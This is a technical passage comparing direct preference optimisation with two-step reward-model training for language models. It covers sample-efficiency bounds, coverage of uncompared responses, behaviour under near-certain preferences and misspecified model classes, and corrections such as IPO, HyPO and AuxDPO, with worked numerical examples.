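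These numbers show how the bounds scale and are not forecasts. The covering numbers alone can change them substantially. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, each covering number is at least √d/2 when λ is small, which is 5 for d = 100. The theorem is stated with Λ_P to the first power, but its proof gives Λ_P². If Λ_R = Λ_P = 5 and the bound uses Λ_P², the crossing moves from 10,000 to 250,000 comparisons. Other constants can be far larger. They grow roughly like exp(3B) in a version of the DPO theorem for multi-step problems, which states them explicitly.

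### Does DPO really win with enough data?

The example in which both dimensions are 100 is inconsistent. DPO's theorem requires the policy features to express every linear reward. If neither set of features contains redundant entries, d_P must be at least d_R, and if the two are equal, the reward class and the class of implicit rewards are the same apart from the limits F and B on the weights. As long as those limits do not bind, both methods return the same policy on every dataset, so one cannot have a regularised gap of order √(d/n) while the other has a gap of order d/(βn).

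The two-step bound is the loose one. By the quadratic formula of the previous section, the regularised gap is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance of the reward error e under any policy. For a linear reward, e = Δᵀφ, where Δ is the error in the weights. The features have length at most 1, so the variance is at most the squared length of Δ, and

regularised gap ≤ ‖Δ‖²/(2β) ≤ (Λ_R²/(2β))·Δᵀ(Σ_D + λI)Δ.

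The regression theorem of Zhu and colleagues gives a last factor of order d_R/(γ²n) for small λ. The two-step method therefore has a regularised gap of order Λ_R²·d_R/(βγ²n), which matches DPO's bound with d_R in place of d_P. Nika and colleagues likewise expand the gap to second order around the optimal weights for DPO, but they bound the reward errors separately for the two-step method, which gives the slower rate. Their proof also adds a term of order 1/√n because the policy step uses only a sample of prompts. The exact Gibbs policy avoids this term because it is optimal for each prompt separately.

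At a fixed β, a lower bound of order √(d_R/n) on the two-step method's regularised gap would contradict the upper bound just derived and the other 1/n proofs for large n. The claimed lower bound comes from a theorem by Zhu and colleagues about the plain gap, which is D plus the regularised gap. At a fixed β, D doesn't shrink as n grows, so a lower bound on the sum doesn't rule out a regularised gap that shrinks like 1/n.

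Nika and colleagues try to remove D by choosing the best possible policy as the reference policy, but the lower bound no longer applies with that choice. The best policy gives only responses with the highest true reward, and a Gibbs policy never gives a response that its reference policy excludes. The two-step method would therefore have a plain gap of zero however bad its reward estimate was.

The square-root rate is still correct while the gap is large. Ji, Di and colleagues found that, when the learner observes rewards, the regularised gap follows the smaller of √(K/n) and K/(βn), switching from the first to the second when the gap falls to about β. The table has the same expressions with d in place of K, and they also cross at a gap of 0.1, the value of β. The crossing therefore marks a change of regime within one problem, and both methods go through it. DPO returns the Gibbs policy of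 its implicit reward, so the square-root argument also applies to it.

With both bounds applied to both methods, and constants and covering numbers again left out, the comparison at β = 0.1 looks like this.

| Comparisons n | Two-step, d_R = 100 | DPO, d_P = 100 | DPO, d_P = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
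| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |

DPO's bound is never better than the bound for methods that estimate the reward separately. If DPO's policy has ten times as many dimensions as the reward, DPO needs ten times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and this ratio holds at every sample size.

The same correction affects the advice about β. Nika and colleagues argue that the two-step method can in effect set β to zero, whereas DPO cannot because d_P/(βn) would grow without limit. For DPO they recommend a β of order √(d_P/n), which gives a bound of the same order. Once the square-root bound applies to DPO too, a small β does no harm as long as the policy class still contains π*. But the weights of π* grow like 1/β, so β cannot be very small if their length is limited to a fixed B.

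Nika and colleagues also bound the error from imperfect training. According to their theorems, gradient descent needs about n steps to reduce the error of the reward estimate by a constant factor and about n/β steps to do the same for DPO, which is ten times as many at β = 0.1. These rates are doubtful. The proof for the reward estimate assumes that the gradient's length exceeds some positive number everywhere, but the gradient is zero at any minimum inside the allowed region. The theorem for the policy step assumes at least as many policy features as there are pairs of a sampled prompt and a possible response, which is unrealistic for text.

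### Are rewards simpler than policies?

The comparison now depends only on the difference between d_R and d_P. Nika and colleagues suggest that the two may be similar when a response is a single choice, but that in problems with many steps a simple reward often still needs a complicated policy. Generating text is a problem with many steps, because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reward model scores the finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response has been written.

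Suppose a response has two tokens and β = 1. The reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise, and the first token, X or Y, has no effect on the reward. The reference policy starts with X or Y equally often, but the second token is good 90% of the time after X and 10% of the time after Y. A reward model doesn't need to learn anything about the first token, but the optimal policy starts with X 68% of the time because the reference policy usually follows X with a good token.

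The general rule has the same form. Shi and colleagues restate a result by Rafailov and co-authors in terms of a function q, which gives the value of a partial response. At the last token, q is the true reward. Earlier in the response it satisfies

q(tokens so far) = β·log Σ_s π_ref(s | tokens so far)·exp(q(tokens so far, then s)/β).

At each step, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a token by exp((change in q)/β). Its token probabilities therefore depend on both the reward and how the reference policy would continue from every possible partial response, so q may be complicated even when the reward is simple.

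Model sizes seem to support the argument. Shi and colleagues point out that InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, although developers might choose a small reward model to save computation. The last layers differ by an even larger ratio. GPT-2 large represents each position in a text with 1,280 numbers, so a linear reward needs 1,280 weights. The model's output layer needs 1,280 weights for each of about 50,000 tokens, or 64 million in total.

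However, the number of weights in a model doesn't always show how many comparisons it needs. Developers usually train a reward model's whole network, which is about as large as the policy it started from. A policy with many weights may also need few comparisons if they affect only a few combinations of those weights. Supporting the argument therefore requires a case in which the two models have the same number of weights and the reward is still easier to learn.

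### A sparse reward with a dense policy

Shi and colleagues construct such a case. A response again has two tokens, a₁ and a₂, and the true reward is

r*(a₁,a₂) = β·(θ_rᵀψ(a₁) + g(a₁,a₂)).

Only k of the d entries of θ_r are non-zero, so the reward is sparse. The term g is one entry of the second token's feature vector. To isolate the first token, the theorem fixes the second token's weights at their true values for both methods, leaving each method d weights to estimate.

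The optimal policy chooses the first token with probability proportional to π_ref(a₁)·exp(θ_rᵀψ(a₁) + V(a₁)), where

V(a₁) = log Σ_{a₂} π_ref(a₂|a₁)·exp(g(a₁,a₂)).

V is the two-token version of q without the first token's own reward. It measures how good an ending the reference policy makes likely after a₁. Shi and colleagues choose the reference policy so that, apart from a constant,

V(a₁) = (2u − θ_r)ᵀψ(a₁),

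where u is a vector with no particular pattern of zeros. Adding θ_rᵀψ(a₁) leaves 2uᵀψ(a₁). The policy's first-token weights are therefore 2u, which is dense, even though the policy class contains the optimal policy and has exactly as many weights as the reward class.

Every response in the comparisons repeats its first token as its second, so both estimation problems reduce to logistic regression on ψ. Shi and colleagues measure the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences over the compared pairs. When errors are small and coverage is good, the regularised gap is proportional to this mean squared error, so a smaller error gives a better policy.

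A learner can exploit sparsity by adding an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes most weights to zero. With this penalty, the squared error of the explicit reward is at most of order √(k·log d/n). The penalty would not help DPO because the policy's weights are dense, and Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of order d/n for DPO's error.

The upper bound is smaller than the lower bound only while n is below d²/(k·log d), which is about 29,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 5. Beyond that, the stated theorem no longer separates the methods. In a closely related construction, Shi and colleagues analyse an ℓ0 estimator, which allows at most k non-zero weights and has an error of order k·log(d/k)/n. The next table sets all constants to 1.

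| Comparisons n | Reward with ℓ1 penalty | Reward with ℓ0 limit | Lower bound for DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.026 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.0026 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.00026 | 0.010 |

If the ℓ0 rate also holds in the construction used for the separation, the reward estimate needs about 38 times fewer comparisons at every sample size. That rate is computationally hard to achieve, because an exhaustive search would have to try about 8 trillion sets of five weights. In ordinary sparse regression, the ℓ1 penalty comes close to the ℓ0 rate when the features are not too strongly correlated, so the limit of 29,000 may be a weakness of the analysis.

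### Where the advantage comes from

The two-step method's advantage depends on the sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues show that without it, maximum likelihood gives both methods an upper bound of order d/n, so splitting the problem into two steps saves no comparisons by itself. It saves them when the learner knows that the reward is sparse and uses an estimator that exploits this. The standard reward loss in the two-step method contains no such penalty, although training a neural network may favour simple functions in ways that the theorem does not describe.

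The lower bound also doesn't account for information available to DPO. V depends only on the reference policy and g, both of which are known in this construction. With two tokens, V(a₁) is a sum over one vocabulary, so it is easy to compute. One could then subtract V from the policy's first-token scores and apply the ℓ1 penalty to the remainder, which is θ_r. One could even find θ_r without any comparisons, by getting u from the features and 2u − θ_r from V. This works because the construction builds the unknown reward into the reference policy, which would not happen by chance. The lower bound also holds for the worst weights within a ball, so it doesn't guarantee a large error for every choice of u and θ_r.

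The argument is stronger for long responses, because V becomes a sum over every possible continuation, which nobody can compute. The two-step method doesn't need this sum to estimate the reward. It handles the continuations in the policy step, where the model generates responses and the reward model scores them, which takes computation but no extra labels. DPO has to fit the effect of the continuations from the labelled comparisons. When labels are harder to obtain than generated text, this is a good reason to learn the reward first, although the theorem proves the advantage only for an artificial task.

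In *DDO-RM*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cite the separation as motivation for a new way of training a policy from a learned reward. They also treat the result cautiously, calling its constructions "deliberately stylized" and not claiming that learning a reward first is always better.

### A test on a small language model

Shi and colleagues also tested data efficiency on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about safety. Starting from this model, they trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model with a single linear output, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They ran separate experiments with labels for the better response and labels for the safer one, each with three random seeds.

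With fewer comparisons, the explicit reward did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. The networks were almost the same size, so the difference is not due to a smaller reward model. This result is consistent with the idea that a reward is easier to learn than a policy.

The test doesn't show that sparsity is the cause, because neither method used a sparsity penalty and nobody measured whether the true reward was sparse. The training settings could also matter. Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times the rate in the same paper's online experiments, and Shi and colleagues say they did not tune the settings extensively. A rate that suits a new linear output may be too high for DPO, which adjusts the probabilities of whole responses. The test also did not train a policy on the explicit reward, so it measured only the first step of the two-step method.

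## What happens to responses that the comparisons do not cover?

The rates in the previous section assume that the data cover the responses that matter. If annotators never see a response, the comparisons alone can't determine its reward, so the estimate depends on which rewards or policies the method allows. Developers can easily limit this estimate by capping an explicit reward, but DPO's implicit reward is harder to cap.

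### A response that no annotator saw

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy produces a and b 49.5% of the time each, and c 1% of the time. Annotators compare a with b many times, prefer each equally often, and never see c.

For this dataset, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio π(a)/π(b), and it is smallest when the ratio is 1. The policies (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) therefore have the same loss, and further comparisons of a with b would not distinguish between them.

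The reward loss doesn't determine r̂(c) either. But if all rewards in the class lie between 0 and 1, the most that the two-step method can favour c is to estimate 0 for a and b and 1 for c. The Gibbs policy then gives c with probability

0.01·exp(1/β)/(0.99 + 0.01·exp(1/β)).

The table assumes the worst case, in which a and b have a true reward of 1 and c has a true reward of 0. The last column is for a policy that almost always gives c, which the DPO loss allows at every β.

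| β | Largest share of c, two-step | Regularised gap, two-step | Regularised gap, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | 5.60 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.10 | 3.30 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.02 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.45 | 1.46 |

The bounded reward gives strong protection at β = 0.5 and almost none at β = 0.1. The comparisons sometimes add more. For example, if a beat b 73% of the time, their rewards would differ by 1, so a would have to score 1 and b 0. Since c could not score higher than a, its probability would be at most 2% at any β.

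As the previous section explained, a DPO policy is the Gibbs policy for its own implicit reward. At β = 0.5, a DPO policy that outputs c half the time has an implicit reward about 2.3 higher for c than for a. A reward class with range 1 excludes a gap that large. If developers allowed only policies whose implicit rewards for any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most 1, DPO would have the same worst case as the two-step method. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) proves that every policy the two-step method can return also minimises the DPO loss, and gives an example of a policy that minimises the DPO loss but that the two-step method cannot return. The example depends on DPO having the larger reward class.

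In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues work out what DPO learns from unlimited comparisons of responses drawn from a policy π_off. The minimiser equals π* up to a constant factor on the responses that π_off can give, and is arbitrary elsewhere. DPO therefore recovers π* only if π_off can give every response that π* can give. Because the Gibbs policy π* can give every response that π_ref can, π_off has to cover all of them, even though the condition resembles single-policy coverage.

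If the compared responses come from π_ref itself, this condition holds, and responses go uncovered only because the dataset is finite. For example, a response with a probability of one in a million has an 82% chance of being absent from 100,000 comparisons.

### How far each policy can move

Suppose the estimated rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The two-step policy π̂ maximises the estimated objective, so it does at least as well on it as π_ref, which has a KL penalty of zero:

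E_π̂[r̂] − β·E[KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)] ≥ E_ref[r̂].

Rearranging gives

E[KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)] ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/β ≤ R_max/β.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove this bound from the Gibbs formula in *The Importance of Online Data*. They take rewards between −R′ and R′, so the bound becomes 2R′/β. The shorter argument above also covers imperfect training, as long as the final policy scores at least as well as π_ref on the estimated objective.

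For DPO, R_max becomes the range of the implicit reward, which only the policy class can limit. The DPO loss computes log(π/π_ref) only for responses in the dataset. PPO computes its penalty on responses that the current policy generates, so if the policy moves towards c, c appears in the samples and the penalty rises.

A bound on KL divergence may still allow a bad policy. In the three-response example, no policy has a KL divergence above log 100, about 4.6. At β = 0.1 the bound is 10, so every policy satisfies it.

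### Two coverage conditions

Song and colleagues turn this difference into a pair of theorems, assuming that π_ref generated the compared responses. Their condition for DPO is global coverage:

π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π and every response.

Global coverage requires π_ref to give every response with probability at least 1/C_glo, because a policy may give the same response every time. Let ε be the mean squared error of the implicit reward differences over pairs from π_ref. Under global coverage, DPO's regularised gap is at most of order C_glo·√ε. The proof uses the earlier decomposition, which involves one response from π* and one from the learned policy. The mean squared error over such pairs is at most C_glo²·ε.

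For the two-step method, the ratio only has to stay below some constant C_KL for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most R_max/β. The gap is then at most of order C_KL·√ε, where ε is now the error of the explicit reward. C_KL is never larger than C_glo.

To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues use three responses, a, b and c, where π_ref never produces c. Their construction starts from the Gibbs policy π* and lowers the implicit rewards of a and b by √ε each. This multiplies both probabilities by exp(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to c. With ε = 0.01, c gets 18% at β = 0.5 and 63% at β = 0.1. Because π_ref(c) = 0, the KL divergence is infinite and J = −∞. Earlier counterexamples relied on large reward errors or on preferences without noise. Here, the implicit reward is within 0.1 of the truth for both covered responses, even in absolute level, which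 comparisons cannot determine.

As in the earlier example of an infinite regularised gap, only the KL term is infinite. The share of c and the loss in true reward both shrink with ε. Language models also give every token some probability, so π_ref(c) is never exactly zero and C_glo is finite, though enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^469 responses of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability below 10^(−469). DPO's guarantee therefore applies to such a model but is useless.

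Song and colleagues use a second construction, which does not need zero probabilities, to show that KL(π_ref ‖ π) can also be arbitrarily large. Suppose π_ref gives one response with probability 1/10,000, and its implicit reward is 10 too high. If all other implicit rewards are exact, the mean squared error is only 0.01. But if all responses are equally good and β = 0.5, the policy gives this response 99.998% of the time. An explicit reward between 0 and 1 can be wrong by at most 1, so the policy would give the same response at most 0.07% of the time.

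The condition for the two-step method is stricter than it looks. Song and colleagues note that a small KL divergence can coexist with an exponentially large probability ratio. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 2 can give a particular response 11% of the time even if π_ref gives it once in a billion. C_KL is then at least 110 million, while C_glo is at least 1 billion.

The earlier limit on the Gibbs policy's probability ratios, here exp(R_max/β), is a better bound and needs no assumption about coverage. The bounded reward therefore accounts for most of the two-step method's advantage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two-step method would fail similarly if the learned reward could grow without limit, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely keep rewards bounded.

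### Which minimiser does training find?

These counterexamples show that bad policies can minimise the DPO loss or come close to doing so. They don't show that training finds them.

Suppose each response y has its own adjustable score s(y), and π(y) is proportional to exp(s(y)). A gradient step on the DPO loss for one comparison raises the score of the preferred response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves all other scores unchanged. In the three-response example, a and b win equally often, so gradient descent from π_ref on the whole dataset does not change the policy, and c stays at 1%. If annotators instead prefer a, the implicit reward of c ends up halfway between those of a and b.

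This also means that DPO may fail to make a high-reward response more likely if the comparisons don't include it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the loss has no explicit gradient signal to do so.

Song and colleagues simulated 500 responses with separate scores and compared only half of them. Under DPO, the average probability of the uncompared half rose. Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy could not cause this, because it keeps the sum of the compared responses' scores constant, so the sum of their exponentials can only grow. The rise must have come from a different starting policy or optimiser.

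A neural network has shared weights, so training on a and b also changes c, which can help. Song and colleagues give an example with the features (1,0), (½,½) and (0,1), in which annotators compare only the first two responses. The true reward weights are printed as (10,1), which makes the unseen third response the worst, contrary to the example's purpose. With the weights reversed, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and comparing the first two responses is enough to infer that the third is better than the second by 4.5. At β = 5 and with a uniform reference policy, both methods converge to about 11%, 26% and 64%, so the probabilities of both compared responses correctly fall from 33%.

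Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features in which the best response was not in the data. DPO and the two-step method both raised the probability of that response, while the probability of preferred responses fell.

Because responses share weights, training can also move probability to nonsense. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a policy that scores a response only by how often each token occurs. If annotators prefer "clear short answer" to "long dull answer", DPO raises the scores of "clear" and "short" but leaves that of "answer" unchanged, because it occurs in both. Eventually, strings such as "clear clear short" have almost all the probability, and the preferred response has almost none.

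*C2-DPO* (2025) traces such collapses to a missing constraint. For each comparison, the loss constrains the relation between the two responses' probabilities but not their overall size, so both can approach zero without increasing the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses during training and found that it gradually fell. The lost probability must have moved to other responses, but the features example shows that these are not necessarily worse.

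### Near-certain preferences

DPO can also move far from the reference policy on responses that annotators did compare. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses, *a* and *b*, where *a* is always preferred. Under Bradley-Terry, this requires an infinite reward difference, so the optimal policy gives *b* zero probability, however large β is.

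Small samples create this situation even when people disagree. If people prefer a 80% of the time, three labels all favour a with probability 51%. A pair with a single label always looks certain. The DPO loss for such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as π(a)/π(b) grows. (Shared weights prevent this unless some choice of weights predicts every label correctly, which a large network can often do.)

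An explicit reward fitted by unrestricted maximum likelihood would diverge in the same way. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits these labels and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy near π_ref. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can stop training early. They could also penalise large implicit rewards, which would have the same effect as penalising large explicit rewards if the two classes match.

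Azar and colleagues instead change the objective. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average probability of beating a response from the data, minus the usual KL penalty. This probability takes the place of the reward and never exceeds 1. Write

h = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

for a preferred response w and a rejected response l. The IPO loss is the average of (h − 1/(2β))² over the comparisons. It pulls the implicit reward difference β·h towards ½ for every pair, while DPO pushes it towards infinity.

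The next table shows how often each method gives a if every label favours a and the reference policy is uniform.

| β | DPO | Two-step, rewards between 0 and 1 | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 88% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Azar and colleagues ran an experiment with three responses and one comparison per pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO converged to always giving a, whatever the value of β. When β = 1, the policy that minimises the IPO loss gives a about 45% of the time, b about 32% and c about 23%.

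IPO gets this stability by changing the target policy. If the true reward difference is 1, response a wins 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, the KL-regularised optimum produces response a 88% of the time, but IPO converges to 61% even with unlimited data, so its regularised gap under the original objective stays at about 0.12. However, IPO's objective does not require Bradley-Terry to hold.

IPO does not solve the problem of uncovered responses. Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a unique minimiser if the policy can give only responses that the data cover, and show that it has infinitely many if the policy can give others. Song and colleagues prove that some of these minimisers have J = −∞ when π_ref excludes the uncovered response.

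In another experiment, Azar and colleagues use a dataset with one win for a over b, one for b over a, and no comparisons with c. They report that DPO ignores the reference policy while IPO's probability for c varies with β, which seems to favour IPO. The dataset as printed cannot explain this difference, because both losses are smallest whenever π(a) = π(b), whatever the values of β and π(c).

### A penalty on the model's own responses

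Song and colleagues repair DPO by restoring the part of the two-step method that depends on c. They analyse a version of DPO that searches only policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most R_max/β. In their theorem, this version has the same guarantee as the two-step method, of order C_KL·√ε.

Enforcing the restriction exactly is impractical, so their algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), minimises

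L_DPO(π) + λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of comparisons. It then generates responses from the current model and uses them to estimate the gradient of the KL term. These responses need no labels, and the method needs no reward model or value network. In the opening example, any positive λ resolves the tie among DPO's minimisers in favour of π_ref. However, when π* differs from π_ref, a fixed λ pulls the policy away from π* even with unlimited data.

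Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, using two Pythia language models and three random seeds. They calculated win rates from GPT-4's judgements.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

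Both methods used β = 0.05. The R_max/β bound means a two-step policy could reach a KL divergence of 69 only if its rewards spanned at least 3.4. HyPO reduced the divergence with a λ of just 0.0001, but training took four to five hours instead of one to two.

On general chat, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 28.4% for DPO. This comparison is less controlled because HyPO also penalised long responses. On summaries, HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better than an implicit one, a possibility their coverage theorems do not address.

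HyPO limits how often the model gives an uncovered response, but determining whether the response is good requires new labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a form of DPO in which the current model generates the responses for each new batch of comparisons. If the first batch is about as large as the coverage coefficient, the updated model better covers the responses of π*, which makes the next batch more informative.

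## What happens when the models cannot represent the truth?

The failures in the previous section arose because annotators had not compared some of the responses. A method can also fail with unlimited comparisons of every pair if realisability does not hold, because it then learns a substitute for the true reward or the optimal policy that may be poor.

### Four cases with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues work out which method has the smaller regularised gap when comparisons are unlimited and training is exact. The second step of the two-step method now searches only the policy class. They also study online DPO, in which annotators keep labelling new responses drawn from a distribution that depends on the current policy.

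| Case | Which method can win | Why | What online DPO changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both classes adequate | Neither | Both methods find π* | Training can follow the regularised objective more closely |
| Only the policy class too weak | Two-step | It learns r* exactly and then finds the best policy in the class | It cannot always close the gap |
| Only the reward class too weak | DPO | DPO finds π*, while the two-step method optimises a wrong reward | DPO already has no gap to close |
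| Both too weak | Neither if the classes match, otherwise either | Each method relies on a wrong reward, explicit or implicit | It can beat both offline methods |

In the last row, the classes match if they express the same rewards. If one class is larger, either method can do better, as examples from Shi and colleagues show. A larger class fits the compared pairs at least as well as a smaller one, but a policy's quality depends on how accurate the reward is for the responses the policy gives. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest judging any reward, explicit or implicit, by its mean squared error in reward differences over pairs drawn from the policy it leads to.

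They consider the first two cases more common in practice than the third, because rewards are often simpler than policies. The third case could still arise if developers pair a small reward model with a much larger policy.

### What DPO converges to

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the substitute that DPO finds. With unlimited labels, its implicit reward is the member r of the class that minimises

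Σ n(x,a,b)·KL(P*(a beats b) ‖ P_r(a beats b)),

where the sum is over prompts and pairs of responses, n(x,a,b) is the number of times annotators compared the pair, and P* and P_r are the Bradley-Terry probabilities under r* and r. This is a projection of r* onto the rewards that the policy class can express. If the class contains r*, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts decide which pairs the implicit reward fits well and which it sacrifices.

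Their example has one prompt and three responses, which we can call best, middle and worst. Subtracting 1 from the rewards in the paper gives 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number t and gives the three responses in the proportions

e^t : e^(−t) : 1.

The reference policy has t = 0, so it gives each of the three responses with probability 1/3. No policy can make a response more than three times as likely as that, so Song and colleagues' global coverage condition holds with a constant of 3.

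Write s = βt. Apart from a shift, the implicit rewards of the three responses are s, −s and 0. Each pair of responses requires a different value of s:

- Best against middle has a true difference of 1, which requires s = 0.5.
- Best against worst has a true difference of 2, which requires s = 2.
- Middle against worst has a true difference of 1, which requires s = −1.

If annotators mostly compare middle with worst, DPO learns a negative s. This correctly raises the middle response above the worst, but this policy class can only do so by lowering the best response. The next table gives the outcome at β = 1 for several ways of choosing pairs. In the 90% rows, the other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally. J is the regularised objective.

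| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | True reward | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| DPO, 90% middle against worst | 16% | 54% | 30% | 0.87 | 0.755 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 | 1.109 |
| DPO, 90% best against middle | 50% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 | 1.120 |
| Best policy in the class | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 | 1.154 |

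In the second row, training makes the policy worse than the one it started from, even though the labels are unlimited and follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The two-step method with an unrestricted reward class would learn r* from the same comparisons and return the policy in the last row. Given the true reward, its second step can never return a policy worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy is one of the policies it can choose.

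Gopalan and colleagues prove the failure for large β using a linear approximation. In this example, the implicit rewards are exactly linear in t, so for every β, DPO learns the same s and the failure occurs.

They also conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to succeed. This is consistent with the theorem by Song and colleagues, which bounds the gap in terms of the implicit reward's error on the data, because here that error stays large however many labels there are.

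The failure requires some pairs to be compared much more often than others. If the other two pairs are equally common, t turns negative only when the middle-versus-worst pair makes up more than about 65% of the data. Two independent draws from this reference policy would produce all three pairs equally often, and DPO would then improve on the reference policy but still fall short of the best policy in the class.

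### The same example in all four cases

The example also shows why the two-step method's advantage depends on its reward class. If the reward model can express only rewards of the form (s, −s, 0), it makes the same projection as DPO and learns the same negative s. The next table gives J for each combination of restricted and unrestricted classes at β = 1. The offline methods use the dataset in which 90% of comparisons are middle against worst, while online DPO always compares two responses from the current policy.

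| Restricted class | Two-step | DPO | Online DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.309 | 1.309 | 1.309 |
| Policy only | 1.154 | 0.755 | 1.152 |
| Reward only | 0.755 | 1.309 | 1.309 |
| Both | 0.755 | 0.755 | 1.152 |

Online DPO almost closes the gap when only the policy class is too weak. To see why, let Δ denote the difference between two responses drawn independently from the current policy, and r̂ the implicit reward. The expected gradient of the DPO loss is

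−E[(σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂))·∇Δr̂].

If σ were a straight line with slope c, the gradient of the loss would equal −2cβ·∇J. Gradient descent on the loss would then be gradient ascent on J, even if the policy class did not contain π*. The curvature of σ causes the remaining shortfall of 0.002 in the table.

Shi and colleagues analyse a more elaborate sampling rule called PILAF. It mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs in which one response comes from a policy further from π_ref and the other from a policy closer to it. The gradient then matches that of J up to an error quadratic in the remaining errors in reward differences. Their bound on this error grows exponentially with the reward range. They also find a numerically checked example in which online DPO with PILAF still does worse than the two-step method because the policy class is too weak.

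When neither the reward class nor the policy class can represent the truth, online DPO does better because its comparisons concentrate on the responses the current policy gives, so the projection is accurate there. This advantage comes from the new labels, so a two-step method that kept refitting its reward to comparisons from its own current policy would have the same fixed point in this example.

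### Tests with a known reward

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2 large, using an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They compared online DPO with a reinforcement learning method simpler than PPO. This method draws pairs from the current policy and minimises the squared gap between the explicit and implicit reward differences within each pair. The gradient of this loss is proportional to the gradient of J for the explicit reward, by the calculation above.

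To simulate an adequate reward class, they gave the two-step method the true reward. To simulate a weak one, they trained only the last block and a linear output of a language model on safety comparisons. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

The two-step method did better with the weak policy, and online DPO did better with the weak reward, as the theory predicts. The methods also differed when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak. When neither was weak, the two-step method still did better than online DPO, and its lead grew as they raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 1 to 4. The two methods would perform equally in this case if training were exact, but a larger reward scale makes the curvature of σ matter more during training.

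The methods compared in these tests differ in more than their model classes. In the weak-reward case, online DPO received labels from the true reward for its own new responses, whereas the two-step method relied on a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. Online DPO might therefore have done better partly because it had better information. The tests also don't include offline DPO, to which most of the theorems apply.

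### A correction for DPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives DPO some of the freedom of a separate reward model. Their starting point is that a restricted policy class cannot respond to every feature of a reward. Suppose β is large, so that the best policy is close to π_ref. Adding a correction δ(x,a) to the reward leaves the best policy in the class unchanged, to a good approximation, if

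E_ref[δ(x,a)·∇log π_ref(a|x)] = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's weights. The condition means that δ has no effect on the direction in which a small change of weights would raise expected reward.

AuxDPO therefore fits the sum of the implicit reward and a correction that satisfies this condition. The correction accounts for the part of r* that the policy class cannot express, so that part no longer distorts the policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the minimiser is as close as desired to the best policy in the class, given unlimited comparisons and a large enough β.

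In the three-response example, the condition requires δ to be equal for the best and middle responses. AuxDPO can therefore lower the worst response's reward by 1.5 relative to the other two and set s = 0.5. All three differences are then correct, whatever the counts. At β = 5, this gives t = 0.100, while the best policy in the class has t = 0.111. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives t = 0.5 and the best policy has t = 0.995, so the approximation is poor, but J rises from 0.755 to 1.121.

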